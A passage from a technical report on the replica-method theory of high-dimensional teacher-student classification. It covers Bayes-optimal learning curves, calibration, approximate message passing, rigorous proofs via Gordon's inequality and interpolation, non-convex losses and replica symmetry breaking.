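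These are equalities between averages over training sets. For the last one, Clarté and colleagues also show that the overlap approaches the same value for almost every training set. They write the squared overlap using two posterior samples, replace one sample with the teacher, and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This shows that the mean square of the overlap cannot exceed $m^2$ in the limit. Since its mean is $m$, its variance goes to zero.

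### One equation for the whole learning curve

These relations reduce the six replica equations to the single one for $q_{\rm bo}$ given earlier. With $q$ short for $q_{\rm bo}$ and the conjugate kept separate, it reads

$$q=\frac{\hat q}{1+\hat q},\qquad \hat q=\alpha\,\mathbb E[g^2].$$

The training set gives as much information about each weight as one measurement of its true value with Gaussian noise of variance $1/\hat q$. The weight has prior variance 1, so the best estimate explains a fraction $\hat q/(1+\hat q)$ of that variance. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved this without replicas.

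For the noisy teacher, $\hat q$ is a single integral:

$$\hat q=\frac{\alpha}{1-q+\tau^2}\,\mathbb E_t\!\left[\frac{\varphi(t)^2}{\Phi(t)\,\Phi(-t)}\right],\qquad t\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{q}{1-q+\tau^2}\right).$$

We can compute the learning curve without iteration by choosing values of $q$, computing the expectation at each one, and solving for the corresponding $\alpha$. The test error is $\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{q/(1+\tau^2)}$.

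The same trick gives the behaviour for large $\alpha$. With noiseless labels, $t$ has a very large variance as $q\to1$, so the density of $t$ is nearly flat where the integrand is not negligible. The expectation is then close to $0.721\sqrt{1-q}$, which gives $\alpha\approx1/(0.721\sqrt{1-q})$. The error is about $\sqrt{1-q}/\pi$, or $0.4417/\alpha$, which matches the rate that Aubin and colleagues report.

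### Why the Bayes-optimal classifier is calibrated

Given the training set and an input $x$, only the teacher is still uncertain, and averaging the oracle's probability $f_*(x)$ over the posterior gives $\hat f_{\rm bo}(x)$ by definition. So for any quantity $h$ that depends only on the training set and the input,

$$\mathbb E[f_*(x)\mid h]=\mathbb E[\hat f_{\rm bo}(x)\mid h].$$

Take $h=\hat f_{\rm bo}(x)$. Among inputs to which the Bayes-optimal classifier assigns probability $p$, the true probabilities average $p$, so $\Delta_p=0$ at every level.

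Setting $h=\hat f_{\rm erm}(x)$ shows that, among inputs to which the ERM student assigns $p$, the true probabilities and the Bayes-optimal ones have the same average, so the student has the same calibration error against both. The argument doesn't depend on the student's form, so it covers any classifier trained on the same data. It averages over teachers and training sets, but in the proportional regime the overlaps converge to fixed values, and the result holds for almost every training set. Clarté and colleagues checked it for unpenalised logistic regression at $d=300$, $\tau=2$ and $p=0.75$, and both estimates of the calibration error fell on the theoretical curve.

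Calibration depends on averaging over the posterior. The averaged probability is $\Phi(\hat w_{\rm bo}\cdot x/\sqrt{\tau^2+1-q})$, where $\hat w_{\rm bo}$ is the posterior mean, the best single weight vector. Using $\hat w_{\rm bo}$ without averaging gives $\Phi(\hat w_{\rm bo}\cdot x/\tau)$ instead. At $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, this divides the score by 0.5 rather than 0.579, so an input with a Bayes-optimal probability of 0.75 gets 0.78, and one with 0.90 gets 0.93. The predicted labels do not change.

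### Approximate message passing

Sampling from a posterior over thousands of weights is slow. Approximate message passing computes the average directly. It keeps an estimate $\hat w_i$ and a variance $c_i$ for each weight and a pull $g_\mu$ for each training example. It starts from $\hat w_i\approx0$, $c_i=1$ and $g_\mu=0$, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the uncertainty of each training score, $V_\mu=\sum_i (x_i^\mu)^2c_i$.
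2. Compute the score itself, with a correction: $\omega_\mu=\sum_i x_i^\mu\hat w_i-V_\mu g_\mu$, using the old $g_\mu$.
3. Update the pull of each example, $g_\mu=g(y^\mu,\omega_\mu,V_\mu)$, and its derivative $g'_\mu$ with respect to $\omega_\mu$.
4. Add up the curvature and the pull on each weight, $A_i=-\sum_\mu(x_i^\mu)^2g'_\mu$ and $b_i=\sum_\mu x_i^\mu g_\mu+A_i\hat w_i$.
5. Set $\hat w_i=b_i/(1+A_i)$ and $c_i=1/(1+A_i)$.

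The correction in step 2 matters most. It removes the shift of about $V_\mu g_\mu$ that learning from example $\mu$ has already caused in that example's score. Without it, the algorithm would count each example's own influence as new evidence.

A different prior changes only step 5. For ERM, the proximal version of $g$ replaces the Bayesian one in step 3, and $\lambda$ replaces the 1 in step 5. Each pass takes about as much computation as a few multiplications by the data matrix.

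In the proportional regime, $A_i$ converges to $\hat q$, and $b_i$ is distributed like $\hat q\,w_{*i}+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi_i$. One pass of AMP therefore corresponds to one iteration of the two equations above, starting from $q=0$. This description of the algorithm's progress is called *state evolution*. At $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, $q$ rises from 0 to 0.836, 0.906 and 0.914 over three passes, close to its limit of 0.915. The first pass amounts to Hebb's rule and gives a test error of 19.5%. The error falls to 17.6% after the second pass and 17.3% after the third, which matches the Bayes-optimal value to three digits.

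For a new input, AMP gives the probability

$$\hat f_{\rm amp}(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat w\cdot x}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sum_i c_i x_i^2}}\right).$$

Barbier and colleagues had shown that AMP reaches the smallest possible mean squared error in predicting the label. Clarté and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that AMP's probability converges to the exact Bayesian one for almost every new input. The mean squared error of any predictor equals the Bayes-optimal error plus the predictor's mean squared distance from the Bayes-optimal prediction. Since AMP matches the optimal error in the limit, that distance must go to zero.

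In the simulation at $d=1000$ with ten million test inputs, the average true probability at each confidence level matched the probability that AMP assigned, as calibration requires. The simulation did not compare AMP with a sampled posterior, so only the proof supports their agreement on individual inputs.

### Where the best classifier is out of reach

With Gaussian teacher weights, the equations have a single solution, and AMP reaches the Bayes-optimal error at every $\alpha$. Binary weights are different. Suppose every teacher weight is $+1$ or $-1$, the labels are noiseless, and the student knows both facts. Step 5 becomes $\hat w_i=\tanh b_i$, and the equation for $q$ becomes

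$$q=\mathbb E_\xi\tanh\!\big(\hat q+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi\big).$$

Now $q=1$, perfect knowledge of the teacher, is always a solution, but for small $\alpha$ there is also a solution with $q<1$. The one with the higher free entropy describes the Bayes-optimal classifier. With noiseless labels, the free entropy is minus the entropy of the labels per weight, and the solution $q=1$ has free entropy $-\log 2$ because the teacher contains one bit per weight. The optimal solution switches to $q=1$ when the labels together carry all of those bits. A label carries at most one bit, so the switch requires $\alpha\ge1$. It happens at $\alpha\approx1.249$, where the optimal test error jumps to zero.

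AMP starts near $q=0$ and stops at the first solution it reaches. Below $\alpha\approx1.493$ that solution has $q<1$, so between the two thresholds AMP fails to find the teacher even though the training set determines it. Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues (2022), in *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron*, found the same pattern with three classes, where the thresholds are 2.45 and 2.89. They call the interval between the thresholds a hard phase, meaning that efficient algorithms are conjectured not to reach the optimal error there. The conjecture is based partly on the belief that AMP is the best first-order method.

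At $\alpha=1.5$, AMP with the binary prior mislabels no new inputs, while logistic regression with the best squared-norm penalty mislabels about 21% of them because it cannot use the fact that the weights are binary.

### How close ordinary training comes

For a Gaussian teacher with noiseless labels, the equations give these test errors. Ridge regression uses its best penalty, $\lambda\approx0.5708$.

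| $\alpha$ | Bayes-optimal | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 2.4% |

Aubin and colleagues tuned the penalty of logistic regression for each $\alpha$ and found an error only about $10^{-5}$ above the Bayes-optimal one. This is surprising, since logistic regression solves a convex problem for a single weight vector, while the Bayes-optimal classifier averages over a high-dimensional posterior. The tuned hinge loss does slightly worse and is almost indistinguishable from the maximum-margin classifier.

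| Classifier | Error for large $\alpha$, noiseless labels |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | $0.4417/\alpha$ |
| Hinge or logistic, $\lambda\to0$ (maximum margin) | $0.500/\alpha$ |
| Ridge, any fixed $\lambda$ | $0.2405/\sqrt\alpha$ |

A counting argument explains the faster rate. A student at angle $\theta$ to the teacher disagrees with it on a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of inputs, so about $n\theta/\pi$ training examples fall in the region of disagreement. By adjusting its $d$ weights, the student can remove most of these disagreements until their number is comparable to $d$, which leaves an error of order $d/n=1/\alpha$.

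Hinge and logistic regression do not achieve this rate if $\lambda$ stays fixed while $\alpha$ grows. For logistic regression, a fixed penalty limits the weight norm to growing like $\alpha^{1/3}$, whereas the maximum-margin norm grows like $\alpha$. With a shorter weight vector, examples in a much wider band around the boundary influence the fit. The best $\lambda$ falls towards zero as $\alpha$ grows.

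Label noise narrows the gap between the losses. At $\tau=0.5$, expanding the equations for large $\alpha$ shows that the error exceeds the oracle's by about $0.25/\alpha$ for the Bayes-optimal classifier and $0.31/\alpha$ for least squares, so least squares needs only about a fifth more data to reach the same error. Noise makes labels near the boundary almost random, so no classifier can locate the boundary as precisely as it could without noise. For both classifiers, the angle shrinks like $1/\sqrt\alpha$, and the extra error is proportional to the angle squared.

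Aubin and colleagues also compare these rates with bounds from standard learning theory. A bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, falls only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. It must hold for every weight vector at once, and for some weight vectors the gap between training and test error does fall that slowly. Their margin-based bound is about $4\sqrt{q/\alpha}$, which grows with the amount of data because the maximum-margin solution has $q$ proportional to $\alpha^2$. The comparison slightly understates how good standard bounds can be, since a classical bound for classifiers that make no training errors falls like $\log\alpha/\alpha$, nearly the right rate.

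With three classes, Cornacchia and colleagues again find that tuned cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, comes close to the Bayes-optimal error. The square loss gives a measurably higher error than the Bayes-optimal one, even with the best penalty. They left open whether tuned cross-entropy keeps the $1/\alpha$ rate for more than two classes.

### A loss that reaches the Bayes-optimal error

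Aubin and colleagues also construct a loss for which ERM matches the Bayes-optimal error exactly. In the ERM equations, $g$ is minus the slope of the Moreau envelope of the loss. In the Bayesian ones, $g$ is the slope of $\log Z_0$. The two sets of equations have the same solution if the envelope equals $-\log Z_0$ at $V=1-q_{\rm bo}$, and solving for the loss gives

$$\ell_{\rm opt}(y,z)=-\min_\omega\left[\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2(1-q_{\rm bo})}+\log Z_0(y,\omega,1-q_{\rm bo})\right].$$

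Applying the same recipe to the prior gives the penalty, which for a Gaussian teacher is the ordinary $\lVert w\rVert^2/2$ with $\lambda=1$, so only the loss is unusual. With noiseless labels, the loss is infinite for a misclassified example, behaves like $-\log(yz)$ just inside the boundary and vanishes very quickly further in. The infinite value is consistent with the true posterior, which gives no weight to a student that gets any training label wrong.

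The loss can be non-convex in general, but it is convex for the probit teacher. It depends on $q_{\rm bo}$, so using it requires knowing how the data were generated, and tuned logistic regression is only $10^{-5}$ behind. Minimising it also doesn't guarantee calibration. Getting a Bayes-optimal probability from the score still requires dividing by $\sqrt{\tau^2+1-q_{\rm bo}}$ and applying $\Phi$.

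### Rules and random facts

Whether logistic regression nearly matches the Bayes-optimal classifier depends on the labels. In the Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training labels are random, and the test error is the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the teacher's rule on new inputs.

At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha\approx2.2$, the Bayes-optimal error is 20.1%, and linear classifiers with the best penalty reach 20.8% with the square loss and 20.9% with the hinge loss. With more data, their errors fall at different rates. The Bayes-optimal error falls as $1/\alpha$ for every $\varepsilon<1$, with a constant that rises from 0.44 without random labels to about 0.67 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The error of ridge regression falls as $0.31/\sqrt\alpha$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$, so at $\alpha=100$ it is 3.1%, compared with roughly 0.7% for the Bayes-optimal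 classifier. The hinge-loss error also falls as $1/\alpha$ at $\varepsilon=0$, but it seems to fall more slowly when any labels are random. Farné and colleagues conjecture this based on numerical evidence.

A likely reason is the behavior of $g$ on badly misclassified examples. In this model $Z_0=\varepsilon/2+(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(y\omega/\sqrt{1-q})$, so $g$ goes to zero for an example far on the wrong side of the boundary. The label of such an example is almost certainly random, and the Bayes-optimal classifier gives the example almost no weight. A convex loss cannot do this, because its slope on a badly misclassified example is at least as steep as on an example at the boundary. The loss that reproduces the Bayes-optimal error here is therefore not convex.

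More parameters help with the model's other task, recalling the random labels. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, a linear classifier can fit every training label only up to about 3.8 samples per weight. Kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs, has no such limit. In the proportional regime a kernel matters only through two numbers, the strength $\mu_1^2$ of its linear part and the strength $\mu_\star^2$ of the rest. On new inputs, kernel ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ then predicts exactly like linear ridge regression with penalty

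$$\frac{\lambda+\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}.$$

On a training input, the nonlinear part adds a term that moves the score towards that input's label. As $\lambda\to0$, the classifier recalls every training label, including the random ones, while its scores on new inputs are still regularized by a penalty of $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$. The best linear penalty is $\pi/(2(1-\varepsilon)^2)-1$. A kernel whose ratio $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ equals this value recalls all the random labels as $\lambda\to0$ and has the lowest test error that the square loss allows. The kernel of a wide network with random first-layer weights and sign activations has a ratio of $\pi/2-1$, which is the best penalty when no labels are random.

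Even so, the error of such a kernel falls only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. Aubin and colleagues' special loss would restore the $1/\alpha$ rate, but the resulting classifier would not recall the facts. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can both reach the $1/\alpha$ rate and recall the facts.

They also tried the task on real images, where the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts to memorise were random labels on cars. For fixed kernels, the trade-off between recall and generalisation was similar to what the theory predicts. Deeper networks that learned their own features reduced the trade-off substantially, but the equations do not cover such networks.

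## When are the formulas proved, and when do they fail?

The replica derivation has three weak steps: exchanging the limits $d\to\infty$ and $k\to0$, continuing from whole-number $k$ to zero, and assuming that every pair of replicas has the same overlap. The first fails in the toy case with rare training sets, and the other two can also fail, so mathematicians have looked for proofs that avoid replicas.

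### Whole-number moments do not fix the average logarithm

In the log-normal example, multiplying the standard Gaussian density of $h=\log Z$ by $1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi h)$ changed $\mathbb E\log Z$ but no whole-number moment of $Z$. The same happens with any factor $1+\varepsilon\sin(2\pi h)$ for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1.

The moment $\mathbb E Z^k$ contains the Gaussian density times $e^{kh}$, which is the same Gaussian moved $k$ units to the right and multiplied by $e^{k^2/2}$. A sine with period 1 does not change when we move it by a whole number, and its average over a centred Gaussian is zero. So every whole-number moment is still $e^{k^2/2}$. For general $k$,

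$$\mathbb E Z^k=e^{k^2/2}\left[1+\varepsilon\,e^{-2\pi^2}\sin(2\pi k)\right].$$

The extra term is zero at every whole number $k$, but its slope at $k=0$ is $2\pi\varepsilon e^{-2\pi^2}$, which is the shift in $\mathbb E\log Z$. This shift is tiny, but no calculation that uses only the whole-number moments can detect it.

Fritz Carlson's 1914 theorem rules out hidden sine terms of this kind when the moments, as a function of complex $k$, grow slowly enough. Log-normal moments grow too fast for the theorem to apply. For the classifiers in this report, however, each sample multiplies the integrand of $Z$ by a factor of at most 1, so when $\lambda>0$ the partition function $Z$ never exceeds the fixed value $\int e^{-\beta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2/2}\,dw$. The whole-number moments therefore determine $\mathbb E\log Z$ at any finite $d$.

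The trouble comes back when $d$ goes to infinity, because the stationary-point calculation keeps only the exponential growth rate of each moment. Suppose $Z$ equals $e^{-d}$ with probability $e^{-d/2}$ and $e^{-2d}$ otherwise. Then

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\log\mathbb E Z^k=\max\left(-k-\tfrac12,\,-2k\right).$$

At $k=1,2,3,\dots$ the rare training sets dominate and the rate is $-k-\tfrac12$. Below $k=\tfrac12$ the typical ones dominate and the rate is $-2k$. Extending the formula for whole-number $k$ down to zero therefore gives a slope of $-1$, while the free entropy is $-2$. In this case the error is detectable because the extended formula gives $-\tfrac12$ at $k=0$, where $\mathbb E Z^0=1$ requires 0, but in general a wrong extension need not produce a detectable contradiction.

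### Convex losses: two vectors in place of a matrix

For ERM with a convex loss, one proof uses an inequality that Yehoram Gordon published in the 1980s. The training inputs enter the risk only through the scores $z=Xw$. A vector $v$ of $n$ Lagrange multipliers can enforce that relation, so the minimal risk is

$$\min_{w,z}\ \max_v\left\{v\cdot(Xw-z)+\sum_\mu\ell(y^\mu,z^\mu)+\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2\right\}.$$

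The labels also depend on the inputs, but only through the teacher's scores $u^\mu$. We can therefore split $w$ into a part $m\,w_*$ along the teacher and a remainder $w_\perp$ of length $\delta\sqrt d$, with $\delta^2=q-m^2$. Apart from the teacher's scores, the data is a matrix $G$ of independent standard Gaussians. This matrix is independent of the labels and appears only in the term $v^\top G\,w_\perp/\sqrt d$.

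Gordon's inequality compares this problem with an easier one, in which

$$\lVert w_\perp\rVert\; g\cdot v+\lVert v\rVert\; h\cdot w_\perp$$

replaces $v^\top G w_\perp$. Here $g$ and $h$ are two random Gaussian vectors, so $n+d$ random numbers do the work of $nd$. The easier problem has an almost explicit solution. The best $w_\perp$ points against $h$, which turns the $h$ term into $-\delta\sqrt d\,\lVert v\rVert$. Maximising over $v$ then gives either zero or infinity, and the problem becomes

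$$\min_{m,\delta,z}\ \sum_\mu\ell(y^\mu,z^\mu)+\frac{\lambda dq}2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\mu(z^\mu-\omega^\mu)^2\le d\,\delta^2,\qquad \omega^\mu=m\,u^\mu+\delta\,g^\mu.$$

Each training score starts at a Gaussian guess $\omega^\mu$, and training can move the scores towards the labels as long as the sum of the squared changes stays within a fixed limit. The same limit gave the separability threshold. Imposing this limit with a multiplier $1/2V$ produces the Moreau envelope, which leads to the optimization problem over three numbers that the replica method gives for ERM.

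The inequality bounds the probability that the true minimum lies below a number $c$ by twice the probability that the easier minimum is $c$ or less. It holds for any loss, but it gives only a lower bound on the training risk. When the loss is convex, we can swap the minimum and the maximum, apply the same comparison to the swapped problem and get a matching upper bound. Christos Thrampoulidis, Samet Oymak and Babak Hassibi worked out this convex version in 2015. To find the student's $m$ and $q$ as well as its risk, we repeat the lower bound for weight vectors whose $m$ or $q$ differs from the predicted value. The bound for these vectors is strictly higher than the minimum training risk, so the minimiser can't be among them.

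Another proof for convex losses uses AMP. Erwin Bolthausen, and Mohsen Bayati with Andrea Montanari, proved that state evolution describes the algorithm exactly for any fixed number of iterations as $d\to\infty$. For $\lambda>0$ the risk curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so a weight vector at which the gradient has length $\gamma$ is within $\gamma/\lambda$ of the minimiser. AMP's gradient is small after many iterations, so the minimiser then has the same overlaps as AMP, and these solve the self-consistent equations.

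### The Bayes-optimal case: a path between two problems

The Bayes-optimal classifier averages over a posterior, which neither of these arguments covers. Barbier and colleagues proved the formula for this case in 2017 using adaptive interpolation, which gradually replaces a hard inference problem with many easy ones as a parameter $t$ goes from 0 to 1.

At $t=0$ the problem is the original one, in which each of the $n$ labels depends on all $d$ weights. As $t$ grows, the weights contribute less to the scores that determine the labels, and independent Gaussian numbers, partly known to the student, contribute more. The student also receives an increasingly precise noisy measurement of each weight. At $t=1$ the problem separates into $n$ one-label problems and $d$ one-weight problems, whose free entropies are the data term and the prior term of the replica formula.

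What remains is to add up how the free entropy changes along the path. Its derivative consists of a simple expression in the two path functions, $q(t)$ and $\hat q(t)$, which supplies the missing term of the formula, plus a remainder that contains the factor

$$Q-q(t),$$

where $Q$ is the overlap of a posterior sample with the teacher. Older interpolation proofs fixed the path in advance and had to bound this remainder. Here the path adapts: $q(t)$ is the average of $Q$ at time $t$, which amounts to solving a differential equation. If $Q$ barely fluctuates around its average, the remainder vanishes.

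That last fact follows from the Nishimori identity and a little extra information about the teacher, too little to change the free entropy per weight. A constant $\hat q(t)$ then gives a lower bound on the free entropy, and a $\hat q(t)$ tied to $q(t)$ by the self-consistent equation gives an upper bound with the same value, which completes the proof.

The theorem covers the noisy teacher, any prior with a finite third moment, and inputs with independent entries that need not be Gaussian. It also confirmed the jump to perfect generalisation for binary teachers, which Géza Györgyi had predicted with replicas in 1990. But each step of the proof uses the Nishimori identity, so it does not cover a student with the wrong prior or noise level.

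### Posteriors with the wrong prior or noise model

Empirical Bayes is a student of that kind, but the logarithm of its posterior density is concave, because the logistic loss is convex and the assumed prior is Gaussian. Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz (2020) showed in *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures* that this concavity is enough to make the overlaps concentrate.

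Their main tool is the Brascamp-Lieb inequality. If the log-density curves downwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction, the variance of a smooth function is at most its mean squared gradient divided by $\lambda$. For the overlap $w^1\cdot w^2/d$ of two posterior samples, the squared gradient is $(\lVert w^1\rVert^2+\lVert w^2\rVert^2)/d^2$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{w^1\cdot w^2}{d}\right)\le\frac{2(q+V)}{\lambda d}.$$

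With $q+V=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $d=1000$, the standard deviation is at most 0.045. A further argument shows that the overlap has the same value for almost every training set. The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded and that the free entropy doesn't fluctuate too much. It extends to overlaps of more than two replicas.

Concentration justifies the symmetry assumption but doesn't give the value of the overlap. *Performance of Bayesian Linear Regression in a Model with Mismatch* (Barbier, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives that value rigorously for linear regression, with a Gaussian assumed prior and any log-concave noise model that meets some growth conditions. The proof compares a system with one that has one fewer sample or weight, which makes rigorous the picture of a student who has not yet seen one of the examples. Whenever the paper's four equations have a unique solution, the free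 entropy and the estimation error converge to the predicted values. The paper leaves the extension to other generalised linear models, including classifiers, to future work. For logistic empirical Bayes, these two papers support replica symmetry but don't prove the full set of formulas.

### Non-convex losses: a bound and an algorithm that meets it

The convexity assumption excludes some students, such as the one whose loss achieves the Bayes-optimal error when some labels are random. It also excludes the non-convex losses that robust regression uses to limit the influence of outliers.

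Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, proved the replica formula for many such losses. Their inputs are Gaussian, the labels depend on a teacher's score, and the student minimises

$$\mathcal A_d(w)=\frac1d\left[\sum_{\mu=1}^n\ell(y^\mu,w\cdot x^\mu)+\sum_{i=1}^d\mathcal R(w_i)\right]$$

over all $w$ with $a\le\lVert w\rVert^2/d\le b$. The loss, the penalty $\mathcal R$ and the allowed region may all be non-convex. The theorem has two conclusions:

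- The minimum of $\mathcal A_d$ converges to a value $\mathcal A^\star$, the solution of a max-min problem over six numbers. Two of these are $m$ and $q$, and the Moreau envelopes of the loss and the penalty supply the function to optimise.
- The overlaps of any sequence of global minimisers converge to predicted values. To read off a quantity $\psi(m,q)$, add $s\,\psi(m,q)$ to the six-number function and differentiate the solution at $s=0$. The derivative must exist, which rules out ties between students with different $\psi$.

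There are three assumptions. First, either the penalty grows at least as fast as a multiple of $w^2$ and the loss grows without limit, or $b$ is finite. Second, at the solution, the proximal operators are continuous and have bounded slopes. Third, the solution satisfies a stability inequality called the replicon condition.

The proof begins with Gordon's inequality. Since the one-sided comparison needs no convexity, the minimum of $\mathcal A_d$ is at least $\mathcal A^\star$ in the limit. The upper bound can't come from swapping minimum and maximum any more, so Vilucchio and colleagues construct a weight vector that attains $\mathcal A^\star$. They start AMP at

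$$w^0=m^\star w_*+\sqrt{q^\star-(m^\star)^2}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $m^\star$ and $q^\star$ solve the six-number problem (this is for a teacher with $\lVert w_*\rVert^2/d=1$). Under the replicon condition the distance between successive iterates shrinks geometrically, and the risk of the iterates tends to $\mathcal A^\star$. The minimum can't exceed the risk of an actual weight vector, so the bounds coincide.

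This algorithm can't be run on real data because its starting point includes the teacher, which is unknown there. Its only purpose is to show that a good student exists.

### The replicon condition

In its general form the inequality is

$$\alpha\;\mathbb E\left[(\partial f)^2\right]\,\mathbb E\left[(\partial_\omega g)^2\right]<1,$$

where $g$ is the pull of a training example and $f$ maps the total pull on a weight to the weight's value. For a squared-norm penalty, $f$ is multiplication by $V$, and $\partial_\omega g=(\mathcal P'-1)/V$, with $\mathcal P'$ the slope of the proximal operator. The condition becomes

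$$\mathcal R_{\rm s}:=\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[(1-\mathcal P')^2\right]<1 .$$

If we disturb AMP slightly at its fixed point, each iteration multiplies the squared size of the disturbance by $\mathcal R_{\rm s}$, so the fixed point is stable when $\mathcal R_{\rm s}<1$. Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless found the first stability condition of this type in 1978, when they showed that the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick solution with equal overlaps is unstable at low temperature.

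Convex losses always satisfy $\mathcal R_{\rm s}<1$ when $\lambda>0$. For them $1-\mathcal P'$ lies between 0 and 1, so $(1-\mathcal P')^2\le1-\mathcal P'$, and the degrees-of-freedom identity then gives $\mathcal R_{\rm s}\le1-\lambda V<1$. Unpenalised least squares has $\mathcal R_{\rm s}=1/\alpha$, which is 0.1 at $\alpha=10$. For the logistic student at $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, $V=1.52$ and the curvature of the loss never exceeds 1/4, so $\mathcal R_{\rm s}$ is below 0.28.

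Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, connect the condition to the Hessian $H$ of the training risk. Differentiating the equation for $V$ with respect to a small constant added to $H$ makes the link explicit:

$$\frac1d\operatorname{tr}H^{-2}=\frac{V^2}{1-\mathcal R_{\rm s}}.$$

As $\mathcal R_{\rm s}$ approaches 1, the minimum develops directions with almost no curvature, and the student can move a long way along them at nearly no cost. (One remark in their paper writes the condition with the proximal step itself where its derivative should stand.)

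For a non-convex loss, $\mathcal P'$ exceeds 1 wherever the loss curves downwards, and $\mathcal R_{\rm s}$ can exceed 1. The loss that counts training errors is an extreme case. Its proximal operator moves a misclassified score to the boundary if the score is within $\sqrt{2V}$ of it and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. The final score jumps at that distance, so its slope and $\mathcal R_{\rm s}$ are both infinite. The theorem therefore does not cover minimising the number of training errors on data that no hyperplane separates.

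The theorem gives usable numerical predictions where it applies. Vilucchio and colleagues compare tuned losses for regression with outliers and find that the Tukey loss, which levels off for large errors, gives a lower estimation error than the square, Huber and Cauchy losses. They also study a negative penalty, $\lambda<0$, which rewards long weight vectors. The risk keeps a local minimum at finite norm until $\lambda$ falls below a critical value. While this minimum exists, gradient descent at $d=1000$ converged to it from small starting weights and diverged from large ones.

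### Does training find the global minimum?

The theorem describes the best student but does not establish whether an ordinary training run reaches it. Montanari and Saeed answer this for some losses by counting local minima. They use the Kac-Rice formula, which gives the expected number of local minima as an integral over all weight vectors. The integrand is the probability density of a zero gradient at each weight vector, weighted by the determinant of the Hessian wherever the Hessian is positive definite. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025) developed this approach for the proportional regime.

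Local minima can be grouped into types by the distribution of their weights and of their training scores. The expected number of each type is at most about $e^{-n\Phi}$, and Montanari and Saeed reduce the exponent $\Phi$ to an optimisation over a few numbers. For $\alpha$ above a constant that depends on the loss and the data, $\Phi$ is positive for every type except one, which solves the self-consistent equations and satisfies the replicon condition. All local minima then share the same overlaps, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. Earlier general results of this sort needed $n$ to grow like $d\log d$. The theorem requires a smooth loss and excludes minima whose weights have a very large norm or where the loss is nearly flat at the training scores.

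To see what happens at smaller $\alpha$, Montanari and Saeed ran gradient descent on the Tukey loss at $d=200$, from 30 random starting points for each of 30 datasets. Above a threshold in $\alpha$ that depends on the noise, all runs on the same dataset ended at the same weights, while below it they ended far apart. The observed threshold is lower than the one in the proof, and they conjecture its exact position from a heuristic argument.

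### When the replicas disagree

Below such a threshold, many separated weight vectors can have nearly minimal risk. Two replicas may then be in the same region or in different ones, so a single number $q$ no longer describes their overlap. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking.

The simplest correction, one-step breaking, allows two values. Near-optimal students form clusters. Two replicas have overlap $q_0$ if they fall in different clusters, which happens with probability $x$, and a larger overlap $q_1$ if they fall in the same one:

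$$P(\text{overlap})=x\,\delta_{q_0}+(1-x)\,\delta_{q_1}.$$

In the replica calculation, this means dividing the $k$ copies into groups of equal size. The group size becomes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 when $k\to0$, and the free entropy must be stationary in $q_0$, $q_1$ and $x$. Parisi repeated this step, dividing clusters into smaller clusters, and each level adds another overlap value. In the limit of infinitely many levels, called full replica symmetry breaking, the overlap has a continuous distribution.

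The corrections often shrink quickly. For the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick magnet, assuming equal overlaps gives a ground-state energy of $-0.798$ per atom, one step of replica symmetry breaking gives $-0.765$, and the exact value is $-0.763$. Michel Talagrand published a proof of Parisi's full formula in 2006.

When replica symmetry breaks, the replica-symmetric formula gives an energy that is too low. For classifiers, it can likewise only underestimate the training risk, because Gordon's lower bound is the same formula and holds for every loss. No such rule tells us whether the formula's test error is too low or too high.

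A recent example is the two-layer network in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026). The student has many hidden units, each reading a separate block of the input. The teacher has the same architecture, and the student minimises the square loss with a penalty. When the labels are the teacher's real-valued outputs, equal overlaps describe the student at every $\alpha$, although the problem is not convex.

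When the labels are only the signs of those outputs, assuming equal overlaps is enough at small $\alpha$. For weak penalties, replica symmetry then breaks over an intermediate range of $\alpha$. The exact solution in this range has full symmetry breaking, but Annesi and colleagues use the one-step version, which is much easier to compute and differs only slightly. Above this range, the student recovers the teacher, symmetry returns and the test error drops sharply. The drop is a jump at $\lambda=0.001$ and gradual at larger penalties. Gradient descent with 2000 weights and 20 hidden units agreed well with the theory, even in the range where symmetry breaks.

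That agreement is not guaranteed. For students whose weights are all $\pm1$, Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, find one-step breaking with $q_1=1$ when the loss counts training errors, so each cluster is a single isolated weight vector. This structure persists at every finite temperature because the factor for one example jumps at the decision boundary. The Gibbs measure describes typical students correctly here, but it is misleading about training because efficient algorithms find rare, dense regions of good students that contribute almost nothing to the measure. Malatesta and colleagues also find that such regions still exist at higher $\alpha$ if the student may make some training errors, and that a message-passing algorithm aimed at them still generalises well where fitting every example is computationally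 hard.

### What efficient algorithms can reach

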